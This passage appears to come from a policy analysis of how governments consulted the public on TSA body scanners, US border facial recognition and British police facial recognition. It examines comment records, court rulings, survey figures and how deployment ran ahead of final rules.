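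Others warned that scanners would lead people to drive instead of fly, which is more dangerous. TSA found no evidence that scanners had reduced air travel, and noted that commenters relied on a 2007 study of earlier security measures. The Competitive Enterprise Institute then used the comments to estimate how many travelers would switch, and concluded that the extra road deaths would far outnumber the lives saved. That estimate is weak, because people who write to the government to object to scanners are much more likely than other passengers to avoid them.

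Some commenters supported the scanners. People with metal implants set off metal detectors every time they fly, and several preferred a few seconds in a scanner to a routine pat-down. Others thought the threat of terrorism outweighed the loss of privacy.

### What the comments changed

TSA made three changes that it attributed to the comments. It replaced its proposed definition of a scanner, which covered any technology "used to detect concealed anomalies without requiring physical contact", with one Congress had written. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *TSA Flouts Law With Vague Rule on Body Scanners* (2013) and others had criticized the proposed definition as too vague. TSA also wrote the requirement for generic outlines into the rule, although Congress had made them compulsory a year before the comment period opened.

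The third change was a "break-even" estimate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had demanded an analysis of risks, costs and benefits in its comment, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*. TSA calculated that the scanners would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack every 5 to 24 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. The calculation doesn't show that the scanners meet this threshold, because TSA did not try to estimate how many attacks they prevent.

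None of these changes altered what happened to a passenger at the checkpoint. The end of detailed body images did, but it resulted from a February 2012 law that required every scanner to use the generic-outline software. TSA withdrew the backscatter machines because their maker could not get such software to work. By mid-May 2013, more than a month before the comment period closed, every scanner in use had the software.

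The public probably influenced this outside the comment period. Passengers had complained to TSA, and newspapers had covered the scanners heavily. In June 2009 the House of Representatives had voted to stop the agency from using them as the primary check, although that measure never became law. EPIC credits this opposition for the 2012 law, which is plausible because the law dealt with the images that people had objected to.

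The policy moved away from commenters' wishes on one point. Several had asked TSA to guarantee the right to choose a pat-down, and the proposal had described scanning as "currently optional" and invited comments on the choice. In December 2015, two and a half years after comments closed, TSA announced that it could require some passengers to go through the scanner, though it said this would happen in very few cases. The final rule contains no right to refuse the scanner.

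### What a court can review

Notice and comment is meant to let the public take part and to give the agency relevant information. Because the agency must answer comments, it creates a written record that a court can check. The court can set aside a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency failed to examine the relevant data or to explain its choice satisfactorily. The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that people had fair warning of what they were commenting on. Judges do not consider whether most commenters agreed with the rule, or whether the judges themselves would have chosen the same policy.

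In May 2016 EPIC and the Competitive Enterprise Institute challenged the final rule on these grounds. Quoting an older judgment, EPIC also warned against a "barren exercise of supplying reasons to support a pre-ordained result". A year later the D.C. Circuit rejected every argument in a memorandum of a few paragraphs, *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS* (2017). The court found that TSA had responded adequately and deferred to its judgment on national security. It also held that the loss of the guaranteed pat-down was a logical outgrowth of the proposal, because TSA had expressly raised the question of opting out there.

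They did not mention that the right to choose a pat-down had helped the scanners survive a constitutional challenge in 2011. TSA argues that the scanners are now even easier to justify because they show generic outlines, and another appeals court upheld them in 2014, so a new constitutional challenge would probably have failed too. But the agency had defended the scanners in 2011 partly by telling the court that passengers could refuse them, and it later withdrew that option for some passengers without asking for comments again.

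Requiring TSA to give reasons still had some value. In 2009 it could answer 30 organizations with a letter that ignored their main request. In 2016 it had to publish its costs, its alternatives and its replies to objections. Because that material was public, EPIC could point out that the analysis of Alternative 3 was missing. Review would have more force in a field where judges defer less.

### Why the number of comments does not measure opinion

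The proposal drew more than 5,500 comments, far more than the number of people consulted in any poll or assembly on AI described so far, apart from the largest surveys. The commenters chose themselves, and their number is less than 0.3 percent of the two million or so people who board a flight in the United States on a typical day. The National Center for Transgender Equality says it prompted nearly 1,000 comments, which could be more than a sixth of the total. EPIC's *Comment on the TSA Nude Body Scanner Proposal* (2013) advised supporters to call the machines "Nude Body Scanners", back Alternative 3 and urge their friends to write in.

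Such campaigns are a proper way for people with a particular stake to be heard, and transgender travelers would have had one or two seats at most in a randomly selected group of 100. But a campaign with a larger mailing list would have produced more comments without any change in what Americans thought. EPIC's *Public Opposes TSA Nude Body Scanners* (2013) took almost 2,000 comments as proof that the public overwhelmingly opposed the scanners, although national polls by ABC and CBS had found majorities in favor of them.

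TSA also relied on doubtful evidence. In disputing claims that scanners put people off flying, it cited the fact that only about one passenger in a hundred chose a pat-down between 2009 and 2013. As a privacy group pointed out, passengers may pick the scanner because it is quicker or less unpleasant than being touched by a stranger. They could choose only between the two searches, with no way to say they wanted neither.

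### Did the procedure produce consent?

One can reasonably argue that it did. Anybody could comment, the agency answered in public, most people told pollsters they approved, and Congress, which voters elect, had pushed for better detection and passed a law on how scanners must work. Congress's role is the strongest evidence, because its members could have banned the scanners and chose to regulate them. But Congress's role would have been the same if TSA had never opened a comment period.

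The comment procedure fails as a way to get consent mainly because nobody could refuse. TSA could not realistically have abandoned hundreds of machines because of public comments, and the court had already found them lawful. TSA doesn't claim to have obtained consent. When commenters argued that a search needs the passenger's agreement, it cited a ruling that the legality of airport screening does not depend on consent.

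Commenters also knew less than TSA about how well the scanners find bombs, which was the most important question. The agency's operating procedures are secret, and it asked to file part of the record in the 2016 case under seal. Some secrecy is justified, since a published list of weaknesses would help attackers, but the Cato Institute argues that an agency can analyze risks and costs in public without revealing technical details. In a study published in 2014, academic researchers got knives, guns and imitation plastic explosive past a backscatter machine. TSA had already removed that type from its checkpoints, so the finding came too late to inform comments on the decision to buy it.

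TSA's rule allows screening that "may include" body scanners, which it defines broadly enough to cover later models as long as they show a generic outline. TSA could therefore probably introduce a more capable scanner, or further limit passengers' option to choose a pat-down, without a new comment period.

The polls cast doubt on some commenters' belief that the public would have rejected the scanners if TSA had asked in 2009, and an agency can lawfully adopt a rule that most commenters oppose. An earlier comment period would have had a more modest benefit. With 40 machines in use, TSA could have tested swabs against scanners at a few airports at little cost. It could also have required suppliers to show that their scanners could produce generic outlines before it bought hundreds of them, some of which it later had to remove because they couldn't.

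## Facial recognition for travelers at the US border

TSA had spent most of its scanner money before it answered the public's comments, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) did much the same with facial recognition. CBP proposed a general rule in November 2020 and finished installing cameras for people arriving by air, by sea and on foot while the rule was pending. The final rule appeared on 27 October 2025 and took effect on 26 December.

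### How the matching works

Before an international flight, the airline sends CBP its passenger list. CBP then assembles a gallery of photographs of those passengers from passports, visas, immigration applications and earlier border crossings. Its software converts each photograph into a template, a string of characters that describes the face. A camera at the arrival desk or departure gate photographs each traveler, and the software searches the gallery for a match. CBP is checking that each traveler is someone it expected, whereas police who use live facial recognition search a crowd for a few wanted people.

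A traveler whose face matches goes on to the officer's questions or boards the plane. If the software finds no match, an officer or airline employee compares the passport with the person by eye, as before. An arriving traveler may also have to give fingerprints. At departure, CBP's enforcement team gets an alert by phone and may come to the gate. CBP has no passenger list for people who cross a land border on foot, so the software compares each face with the photograph in that person's travel document.

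In the final rule, CBP (2025) estimates that the system correctly matches at least 98 percent of travelers and wrongly matches 0.02 percent. The agency expects to photograph about 99 million departing air passengers a year, so a 2 percent failure rate would mean about 2 million manual checks. Most should be quick, but CBP acknowledges improper delays in some cases. The agency reports no measurable difference in match rates by age, sex or nationality. It does not record race and uses citizenship as a stand-in, which can't show whether the system fails Black Americans more often than white Americans.

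How long the government keeps a photograph depends on the traveler's citizenship. CBP deletes a US citizen's photograph once it has confirmed the person's citizenship, within 12 hours at most. It keeps a noncitizen's photograph for up to 14 days and sends a copy to a biometric database run by its parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which can hold it for 75 years. Lawful permanent residents count as noncitizens. Other federal agencies and foreign partners can see the stored photographs with DHS approval. Airlines and airports supply cameras at departure gates but may not keep the images, and CBP says that 14 assessments found none of them doing so.

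### Growth while the rule was pending

Congress first ordered an entry and exit system in 1996 and pressed for it repeatedly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry-exit*. CBP has taken fingerprints and photographs from many arriving noncitizens since 2004. Collecting them at departure is harder because American airports generally have no area where officers check people on their way out. Until December 2025, regulations let DHS collect biometrics from departing noncitizens only in pilot programs, at up to 15 airports or seaports. The regulations also exempted people under 14 and over 79.

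| Date | The rule | The cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Exit pilots capped at 15 airports or seaports | CBP starts using facial recognition at a few departure gates |
| November 2020 | DHS proposes to drop the cap and photograph noncitizens of any age | Installation at arrival points under way |
| End of 2022 | Comments closed 21 months earlier, no final rule | Arrivals covered at every international airport and all 185 pedestrian sites |
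| End of 2023 | Still no final rule | Arrivals by sea covered too |
| October 2025 | Final rule | Exit checks at 57 airports |
| October 2026 | In force for ten months | Exit checks at 66 airports |

The figure of 57 airports, nearly four times the cap, comes from Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025). CBP attributes the growth to airlines and airports that joined voluntarily, but this does not explain how 57 airports fit within a limit of 15. Biometric Update's *New CBP rule paves the way for nationwide biometric exit system* describes the rule as formalizing a practice that had been growing since 2015.

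The exit program still has gaps. Under the proposal, it was expected to be 97 percent complete by 2024, but CBP has now given itself another three to five years for airports and seaports. The agency has still passed a billion checks, according to McConvey (2026), *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11*.

CBP puts the program's total cost from 2017 to 2029 at $1.63 billion, before subtracting time saved at arrival desks. About $833 million of that, or 51 percent, fell in the years before the final rule. The agency's analysis treats this earlier spending as a sunk cost, which no decision could recover. This is sound economics, but it lets an agency make its own proposal look cheaper by building the program before the rule is final.

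One commenter asked CBP to make sure travelers understood the system before it became mandatory. CBP replied that years of voluntary pilots had been "giving the public the opportunity to adjust to this new process", but people can adjust to a process without consenting to it.

CBP had a good reason to run the pilots, since it could not have given commenters useful figures without them. It tested fingerprint and iris scanners as well as cameras, and measured how long each step took. But a trial at 15 airports would have supplied those figures, and CBP could have stopped there until it had responded to the public's comments.

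### The comments and the replies

DHS gave the public 30 days to comment on the proposal, then another 30 days from 10 February 2021 in response to the first comments. It received 320 comments in total, compared with more than 5,500 on body scanners, from individuals, advocacy groups, legal aid providers, professional associations, and state and local governments. A majority opposed the rule, but, as with the scanners, this is weak evidence of what the wider public thought. The low total suggests that few travelers knew about the proposal, even though CBP had issued two press releases. Two commenters said they had only just heard of it.

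Many objected on privacy grounds, and several feared that the government would use the photographs for surveillance. CBP answered that the program "is not a surveillance program". It places its cameras in plain view, only where travelers already have to prove who they are, and takes no images from security cameras.

Commenters also worried about what happens to the photographs after CBP takes them. The rule lets DHS photograph noncitizens to establish their identity "or for other lawful purposes", a phrase that several commenters called vague. CBP kept the phrase and explained that data it retains may support other law enforcement. TSA already uses the matching service at baggage counters and security checkpoints. A commenter also accused CBP of changing its justification for the cameras by promoting them during the pandemic as a way to avoid infection. CBP replied that it was only pointing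 out a further benefit.

Some commenters wanted the software to compare each traveler with their own passport photograph, as it does for pedestrians, rather than with a gallery. CBP gave reasons against this that a critic can check, saying that it would slow inspections and force airlines to buy equipment that reads passport chips. Others asked what data the vendor had used to train the software. CBP said this was proprietary and referred them instead to tests by the government's standards institute, which ranked the vendor among the top five in most categories.

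Others doubted that the program was worthwhile. CBP credits its exit pilots with identifying 444,552 people who had overstayed their visas, and its entry checks with catching more than 2,000 impostors carrying genuine documents since 2018. The overstayers were already leaving, so the main benefit is a record that can keep them from returning for years. The exit checks do nothing about people who stay. The impostor cases are better evidence for the cameras, because someone using another person's real passport is hard to spot by eye. CBP did not try to estimate the value of either benefit.

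A few commenters argued that the rule violated constitutional rights, including the protection against unreasonable searches. *CBP finalizes rule for mug shots of all foreigners* (Papers, Please!, 2025) repeats that objection to the final rule. CBP considers a photograph non-invasive and says it has a legitimate interest in knowing who crosses the border.

DHS adopted the proposal "without substantive modification". The differences were small:

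- The text says "alien" where the proposal had said "noncitizen".
- The cost analysis covers arrivals by air, by sea and on foot, which the proposal had left out for lack of data.
- CBP raised its estimate of how many citizens decline to have their photographs taken, after commenters called the original figure too low.
- DHS invited a further 30 days of comments on the three arrival systems.

The comments did not exempt anyone from being photographed or shorten the time any photograph was kept. The last invitation to comment described the arrival systems as "newly implemented", although CBP had completed the ones at airports and pedestrian crossings nearly three years earlier. It accepted comments only on how the systems collect photographs, what they cost and what they achieve.

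### Opting out

A US citizen who doesn't want to be photographed can tell the officer or gate agent, who then checks the passport by eye. Noncitizens have no such right, and may be found ineligible to enter if they refuse on arrival, or in violation of the terms of their stay if they refuse on departure.

This shows that individual consent can work at a border in a way it can't on a street. Each traveler stops at a desk or gate, staff have another way to check identity, and one person's refusal does not affect the next in line. So CBP could offer noncitizens the same choice, as one commenter proposed. The best argument against this is that people traveling on somebody else's passport would be especially likely to decline. In its reply, CBP instead cited its legal authority.

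Two commenters noted that children can't consent and asked CBP to require a parent's permission. CBP said it requires this for its voluntary programs. It disagreed that photographing children was inappropriate because they can't consent, and argued that the photos would help expose traffickers. For noncitizens, then, CBP relies on its power to inspect people and does not claim to have their consent.

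Very few citizens opt out. CBP's first estimate was 0.18 percent, or about 23 of the 13,000 travelers sampled over two days at one airport in 2019. A second study in 2021 found a rate of 0.28 percent at departure gates. Internal records show 0.13 percent for arrivals by air, or about one citizen in 770, and 0.21 percent for pedestrians.

CBP uses these rates to estimate costs. They could reflect citizens' approval, but they could equally mean that citizens didn't know they could refuse or feared missing a flight. In the rule, CBP admits that some places may have lacked adequate signs, and that some locations may not have told travelers about the handout explaining how to opt out. It is also aware of citizens who say that after declining they faced extra inspection or were told they could not board.

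Responsibility for the choice is divided. CBP writes the wording of the signs but doesn't manage airport departure areas, where travelers usually have to ask an airline employee who is busy boarding a flight. CBP says it trains its own officers on the right to refuse and regularly audits the signs. After a 2020 GAO audit, it also launched an updated website that lists where it uses the cameras and how to request another check. The website mainly helps people who look it up before they travel.

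None of these measures shows what happens when someone declines the photograph. An outside auditor could find out fairly cheaply by sending citizens to a sample of gates to decline it, then recording whether staff knew the procedure, how long the check took and whether anyone boarded late. If refusing turned out to be easy and well advertised, a refusal rate of one in several hundred would be decent evidence that most citizens don't mind.

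Newer cameras may make it harder to refuse a photo in time. San Francisco International Airport's *Clearing Customs at SFO Just Got a Whole Lot Faster* (2026) announces cameras that capture arriving citizens' faces automatically, and credits the program with cutting citizens' waits by an average of 25 percent nationally. Kimery's *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (2026) reports that CBP also wants to photograph members of Global Entry, its faster lane for pre-approved travelers, as they walk through those terminals. Those members volunteered for Global Entry, but if the design spreads to other lanes, citizens who want to refuse will have to notice the camera and speak up before reaching it.

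### Whether Congress had already consented

CBP answered many of the objections by saying that Congress had told it to build the system. The rule cites eight statutes, the earliest from 1996 and the latest an act of 2015. Congress also set aside up to $1 billion in fees on certain work visas to pay for the system. CBP officials testified about facial recognition at House hearings in 2019 and 2020, so members knew which technology the agency had chosen, and Congress did not use its power to ban it.

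Elected representatives repeatedly asked for the system, under presidents of both parties. This is better evidence of public consent than anything in the comment record, because the 320 commenters seem to have had no greater right to speak for the country.

But Congress ordered only a biometric record of entries and exits. CBP itself compared fingerprints, irises and faces, and chose faces because the government already had the photographs, the equipment was cheaper and travelers were used to cameras. Commenters argued that Congress had treated biometrics as meaning fingerprints. They also cited a 2018 law with a provision that one of its sections does not permit CBP to expand biometrics beyond what earlier acts had authorized. CBP replied that its existing powers cover photographs.

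The choice matters because a camera can capture a face from a distance, while a traveler has to stop and touch a reader to give a fingerprint and usually knows it is happening. A lawmaker who voted for biometric exit in 2004 might have accepted fingerprint readers at departure gates but objected to cameras that identify people as they walk past.

Legislatures can't choose every piece of equipment, which is a good reason for an agency to consult the public about how to carry out a goal even when Congress has set it. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about body scanners when it held that TSA's broad duty to search for weapons did not excuse it from taking public comments on how to conduct the search.

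Congress's silence on other uses is harder to read as agreement. CBP argues that the 2004 act, one of its main sources of authority, does not limit the data to recording entries and exits. That may be a correct reading of the statute, but treating it as consent turns a request for travel records into permission for any lawful use the government later thinks of.

It is also unclear whether Congress, which authorized the system, speaks for the people who must be photographed. They are noncitizens and can't vote in federal elections, while citizens can decline the photograph. Public comment was one of the few formal ways for lawful permanent residents, who live and pay taxes in the country, to object.

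Kimery (2026) reports in *US House intelligence report urges CBP to use land border biometrics* that in September 2026 the House Intelligence Committee urged CBP to collect more biometrics at land borders so that it could track travelers and "build profiles". Eleven months earlier, CBP had assured commenters that the program was not for surveillance. A committee can't change the law by itself, but its request shows how easily the stored photographs could be used for surveillance despite that assurance. Even the biometrics trade group IBIA, which has asked Congress for more screening at land borders, wants safeguards on profiling, according to Kimery (2026) in *Biometrics industry urges Congress to expand border screening*.

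CBP can still ask the public earlier at the land border. McConvey (2026), in *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system*, lists vehicle screening and incomplete exit systems among the remaining obstacles. WBAP's *AI Facial Recognition Tested At Texas Border To Verify U.S. Exits* (2026) describes a trial on people walking out of the country over the Progreso International Bridge. CBP has promised to publish a notice and take comments when it moves to large-scale use in these settings. But the promise refers to "newly implemented" systems, a phrase CBP used in 2025 for cameras that had been running for years. If CBP published the Texas results and asked for comments before buying equipment for other crossings, commenters could affect which tool it chose.

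## The British consultation on police facial recognition

British police began using facial recognition without an instruction from Parliament, which has still not passed a law on it. In the US, Congress had ordered a biometric border system years before CBP chose cameras for it. By the time the British government asked the public what a law should contain, in December 2025, ten police forces had already used live facial recognition. The government drew on a survey, an open consultation and a dialogue with under-represented groups, and it paid for more cameras before responding to the public's views.

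### The existing law and the Bridges case

Police in England and Wales rely on common law powers, which judges have recognized over time, and on general equality, human rights and data protection laws to use facial recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) illustrates how hard these rules are to follow. To learn why officers may scan faces on the local high street, a resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national police guidance document, and the force's own policies and assessments.

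Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged these powers in court. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition near him on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest he attended outside an arms fair the following March. He was not on a watchlist. The campaign group Liberty supported his case, and the ICO, the data protection regulator, told Computer Weekly that it had intervened on his side. He lost in the High Court in 2019 and won most of his appeal in August 2020.

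The Court of Appeal's main objection was that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category covered anyone the police wanted intelligence about. The judges also found fault with the force's data protection assessment, and held that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not excuse the police.

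Bridges lost his argument that the court should weigh the benefits to policing against the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, perhaps 500,000 people. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and that it did not carry more weight because many other people experienced it too. Courts that reason this way will rarely find a camera on a busy street disproportionate, so someone else has to decide whether a community accepts being scanned.

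Clearer police policies could fix the main fault the court found, so the ruling did not require an act of Parliament, and police went on using the technology under new guidance. In the consultation paper, the Home Office maintained that a legal framework existed but conceded that it was too complicated to reassure the public consistently, or to give police the confidence to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale". Ministers therefore wanted the new law partly so that police could use facial recognition more.

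### A survey, an open consultation and a dialogue

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) describes an online survey that ran from 6 to 24 January 2025. Researchers invited a random sample of 9,676 people in England and Wales from a standing panel, whose organizers had recruited members through their home addresses. They got 3,920 usable responses, a rate of 40 percent. The Norwegian deliberative poll on AI attracted fewer than one in a hundred invitees, but the British panel members had already agreed to answer surveys. The researchers invited extra people from ethnic minorities and South Wales, then weighted the answers to match the population. After weighting, the sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,706 people, so a result of 64 percent has a margin of error of just under two percentage points.

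Only 25 percent of respondents had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of facial recognition, and 11 percent had never heard of it. They spent about 15 minutes on the questionnaire, which described each use of the technology in a paragraph and gave no arguments for or against it. The Home Office consulted police chiefs, the College of Policing and its own ethics advisers while drafting the questions, and it lists no campaign groups among those it consulted.

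Respondents may also have assumed that stronger rules existed. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* found significant gaps in public awareness of how little regulation there is. Respondents also could not have known about the latest tests for bias, because the Home Office published the results only in December 2025, a few hours after the survey, according to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition tech use*. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had found that the software police used was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. In the survey, 20 percent of respondents had picked possible bias as a concern.

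The open consultation ran for ten weeks, from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office asked which technologies and organizations a new law should cover, when police should need higher authorization, and what powers a watchdog should have. It received 1,261 completed online forms and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and rightly did not treat them as representative of public opinion, since the respondents were self-selected.

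The Home Office concluded that the public supported a specific law but had "differing views" on how to design it. For example, techUK and Statewatch both wanted a statute but disagreed about what it should do. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, supported clear and consistent regulation as a way to keep public support. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* called for broad prohibitions on live facial recognition by police and businesses, with an independent body approving any exception.

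The consultation paper's questions did not distinguish between the three police uses of facial recognition, which are live, retrospective and *operator-initiated*. In operator-initiated use, an officer photographs someone on the street with a phone and searches for the face in a police database. The Home Office explained that the questions covered all three together because the new law had to apply to every existing and possible use. But the survey it published the same day showed that the public does distinguish between the three. Someone who was happy for police to search CCTV stills but opposed live facial recognition vans on the high street had to explain this in the comment boxes.

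Some of the questions did cover future uses of a dual-use tool, which few surveys ask the public about so early. One was whether the law should be flexible enough to include new types of technology, or whether Parliament should consider each one. The paper's example of what the law might cover is software that looks for signs of suicidal intent in the way people move. The consultation also asked when police should be able to search other government databases by face. The government keeps passport photographs for 80 years, and people who applied for passports did not agree to have their photographs used in police searches.

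The third exercise was a public dialogue, which the Home Office describes as "targeted engagement with under-represented groups". The introduction to the government's response gives the size of the survey but not of the dialogue, and does not describe how their findings differed. There was good reason to hold a dialogue, because White respondents and people aged 55 and over were more likely to support police use in the survey, while Black, younger and LGB+ respondents were more likely to oppose it. The survey had only 207 Black respondents, so the margin of error is at least seven percentage points when they split evenly on a question. A dialogue can't provide a more precise estimate, but participants can explain what they object to and what might change their minds.

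### What 64, 88 and 97 percent mean

The survey's general question was how far people support or oppose "the use of facial recognition technology in policing". Sixty-four percent supported it, 11 percent opposed it, and the remaining quarter took neither side. Only 14 percent of all respondents supported it strongly.

Respondents then read short descriptions of particular uses and rated each use as always, usually, sometimes or never acceptable. The table shows the percentages, leaving out those who were unsure.

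| Use | Always | Usually | Sometimes | Never | At least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, to identify a suspect | 36 | 45 | 16 | 1 | 97 |
| Live, to find vulnerable people | 31 | 35 | 26 | 5 | 91 |
| Live, to find suspects | 24 | 35 | 29 | 8 | 88 |
| Operator-initiated | 17 | 32 | 34 | 11 | 84 |

The same people gave these answers in the same session, so the difference between 64 and 97 percent did not come from people changing their minds about the police. The second question was easier to agree with because it described a sensible use and offered three degrees of acceptance but only one of refusal. Respondents fell outside the 97 percent only if they were unsure or thought police should never compare a suspect's picture with a database.

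"At least sometimes" therefore covers very different opinions. Of the 88 percent who accepted live facial recognition for finding suspects, a third accepted it only sometimes. The 88 percent would include someone who would allow it only during a terrorist attack as well as someone who would have it on every high street. If the Home Office had counted only "always" and "usually", it would have reported 59 percent, and a campaigner could truthfully report that only 24 percent think live use is always acceptable.

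Many people who answered "never" also made exceptions when researchers asked about particular offenses. Of the 306 who rejected live use, 54 percent accepted it for murder, and only 30 percent still rejected it for every offense. Most people on both sides seem to hold conditional views, which a single figure for support or opposition does not show.

Support for live facial recognition depended as much on the location as on the crime. Asked to select acceptable locations, 81 percent of respondents chose airports, 61 percent shopping centers and high streets, and 37 percent residential streets. In a question about crime levels, 79 percent found live use always or usually acceptable in areas with a lot of crime, compared with 36 percent in areas with little. The Home Office published these answers only for the whole sample, so they do not show what people who live in high-crime areas think about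 cameras there.

Four percent of respondents said they would completely avoid a public area if they knew police were using live facial recognition there, and another 17 percent would consider avoiding it or spending less time there. Ethnic minority respondents were more likely to give these answers. Discouraging people from using public places is a harm that the 88 percent figure does not measure.

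The descriptions also left out some of the ways police use the technology. The live scenario involved a police van, whereas the cameras that police later tried in Croydon were fixed in place. The scenario described a match with a "suspect", but police also look for people they do not suspect of a new offense. The Home Office reported that at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven who had breached court orders or the rules on registration. Many respondents would probably approve of such checks, but the survey did not ask about them.

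The government's consultation paper cited the two in three who support police use, along with their worries about misuse and false identification. A Home Office news story published the same day gave the 97 and 88 percent figures and described the department's spending on the technology. As background, the survey report cited about 70 percent support in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2019 poll. But the institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) had concluded from that poll that there was "no unconditional support" for police use, and that support depended on limits and safeguards.

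Trust in the police may be the best single predictor of these answers. Support was 81 percent among people who trust the police completely and 30 percent among those who do not trust them at all. Some respondents may have been judging the police rather than the software, and their opinion could change after a police scandal unrelated to the technology.

### More cameras before an answer

The government asked for views on the rules while use of the technology was growing. In October 2025, two months before the consultation opened, police began a pilot of fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon. There was then no Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees this field. William Webster took up the post on 1 November, after the biometrics half of the job had been vacant for almost a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police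 facial recognition plan*.

On the day the consultation opened, the Home Office announced that it had invested £12.6 million in facial recognition the previous year, including £2.8 million for live use through vans and fixed-camera pilots. It was investing another £6.6 million that year. Ten forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by then. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 had, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Handheld matching also spread. The consultation paper reported that two forces had it, and Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* found several, including Merseyside Police.

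The government had promised to respond within 12 weeks, which meant early May 2026 if counted from the closing date. It responded on 4 November, six months late. In June a coalition of digital rights groups wrote to the Home Office setting out the "minimum, necessary" protections for the coming law, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). By November the government had spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans available to police.

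It had also introduced a new purpose, administrative immigration enforcement. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) summarizes Home Office documents from October on using live facial recognition for this enforcement, which concerns whether people may be in the country and is often not a criminal matter. The consultation paper had defined law enforcement purposes as dealing with crime, carrying out criminal penalties and protecting public security. Neither that definition nor the survey's scenarios would have led people to expect the new use. The3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead officers to stop the wrong people.

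Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that had given evidence to the Citizens' Biometrics Council, had asked for a pause at the start of the consultation. Its director, Silkie Carlo, said a government taking the consultation seriously would halt police use of the technology until the outcome was known, instead of paying for more.

British consultation law did not help the critics much. English judges require a public body that consults to do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage, but the proposal here was the new law, which nobody had written yet. Ministers decided on the vans separately, under existing powers. A government can therefore consult properly on the rules for a technology while making it steadily harder to decide against the technology itself. The American public was in a similar position when comment law made TSA consult on its scanners only after it had deployed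 them.

The Croydon pilot ended in March, a month after the consultation closed, so respondents could not comment on its results, which could have been the consultation's best evidence. Keeping the consultation open until the summer would have solved this with almost no drawback.

### Why the government did not pause

Ministers argued that the technology was lawful and catching dangerous people. In her foreword to the consultation paper, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, reported that live facial recognition had led directly to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025, over a quarter of them related to violence against women and girls. Police also made 127 arrests using retrospective searches after the riots of summer 2024. Jones was also encouraged by the survey, which she read as support for police use with the necessary safeguards.

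These reasons have merit. At the rate Jones gave, stopping live use for the 11 months between the start of the consultation and the response would have meant about 880 fewer arrests of this kind in London. Police would have caught some of those people anyway, but probably not all, and the delay would have harmed the victims of those who were not caught. The Court of Appeal had not banned the technology, and the survey did not suggest that most people wanted it switched off.

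The Croydon results are weaker evidence because the Home Office compares Croydon only with itself a year earlier. It reports 173 arrests, a 10.5 percent fall in crime, and a 21 percent fall in offenses linked to violence against women and girls. To know how much of the fall the cameras caused, researchers would have to compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras, as the criminologists did for American plate readers.

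The arguments for continuing to use facial recognition also do not justify expanding it. The government could have kept the existing vans in use and held off on new vans, new forces and new purposes until it had responded to the consultation. This freeze would have preserved nearly all the arrests Jones cited. Neither side paid it much attention, because ministers' strongest arguments were for continuing to use what police already had, and critics such as Carlo asked for a complete halt.

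Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing who supports the technology, said the consultation had been "absolutely necessary" to make sure the public found it acceptable. For it to serve that purpose, the public's answer had to be able to change what police did next. By November 2026 the police had more facial recognition vans, and a government that decided against them would have had to explain the lost arrests and the wasted money.

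### The response of November 2026

The government plans to put the new rules in a Police Reform Bill. The law would give police and other public bodies duties and specific powers to use biometric and similar technologies. It would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that officers use it only when they believe wanted people could be in an area.

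That test may not meet the Court of Appeal's objection to rules that left officers to decide where cameras could go. The test relies on what officers believe, and wanted people could be present in almost any busy shopping street. A detailed code could narrow the test, for instance by requiring recent evidence about a particular place. The government has promised a legal code of practice that every force must follow, which it will write in consultation with the new watchdog.

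The watchdog would combine and extend the existing oversight roles. It would advise on standards, monitor compliance and make recommendations to ministers about new technologies. In extreme cases, it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. This would improve on the present system, in which a private citizen had to bring the case against South Wales Police and waited more than two and a half years after the first scan for a ruling in his favor. But a judge would make the final decision, and the watchdog would normally act after the police had started using the technology.

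The clearest change since the consultation paper seems to be a legal code for businesses such as shops. In that paper, the government proposed to limit the new framework to law enforcement, leave shops under existing data protection law, and consider whether others should take the framework into account. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, was among those who asked for a wider scope. It also wanted the law to define technologies by their use, so that new products could not fall outside it.

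Civil liberties groups called live facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate" as the government announced its plans, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded more favorably on 17 November. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomed the plan as a step toward a clear legal basis. He was pleased that it covered public services beyond the police and that Parliament could add technologies later. He expects police to build facial recognition into existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones. He had also seen forces working in different ways at recent deployments, six years after the Court of Appeal asked for clearer rules.

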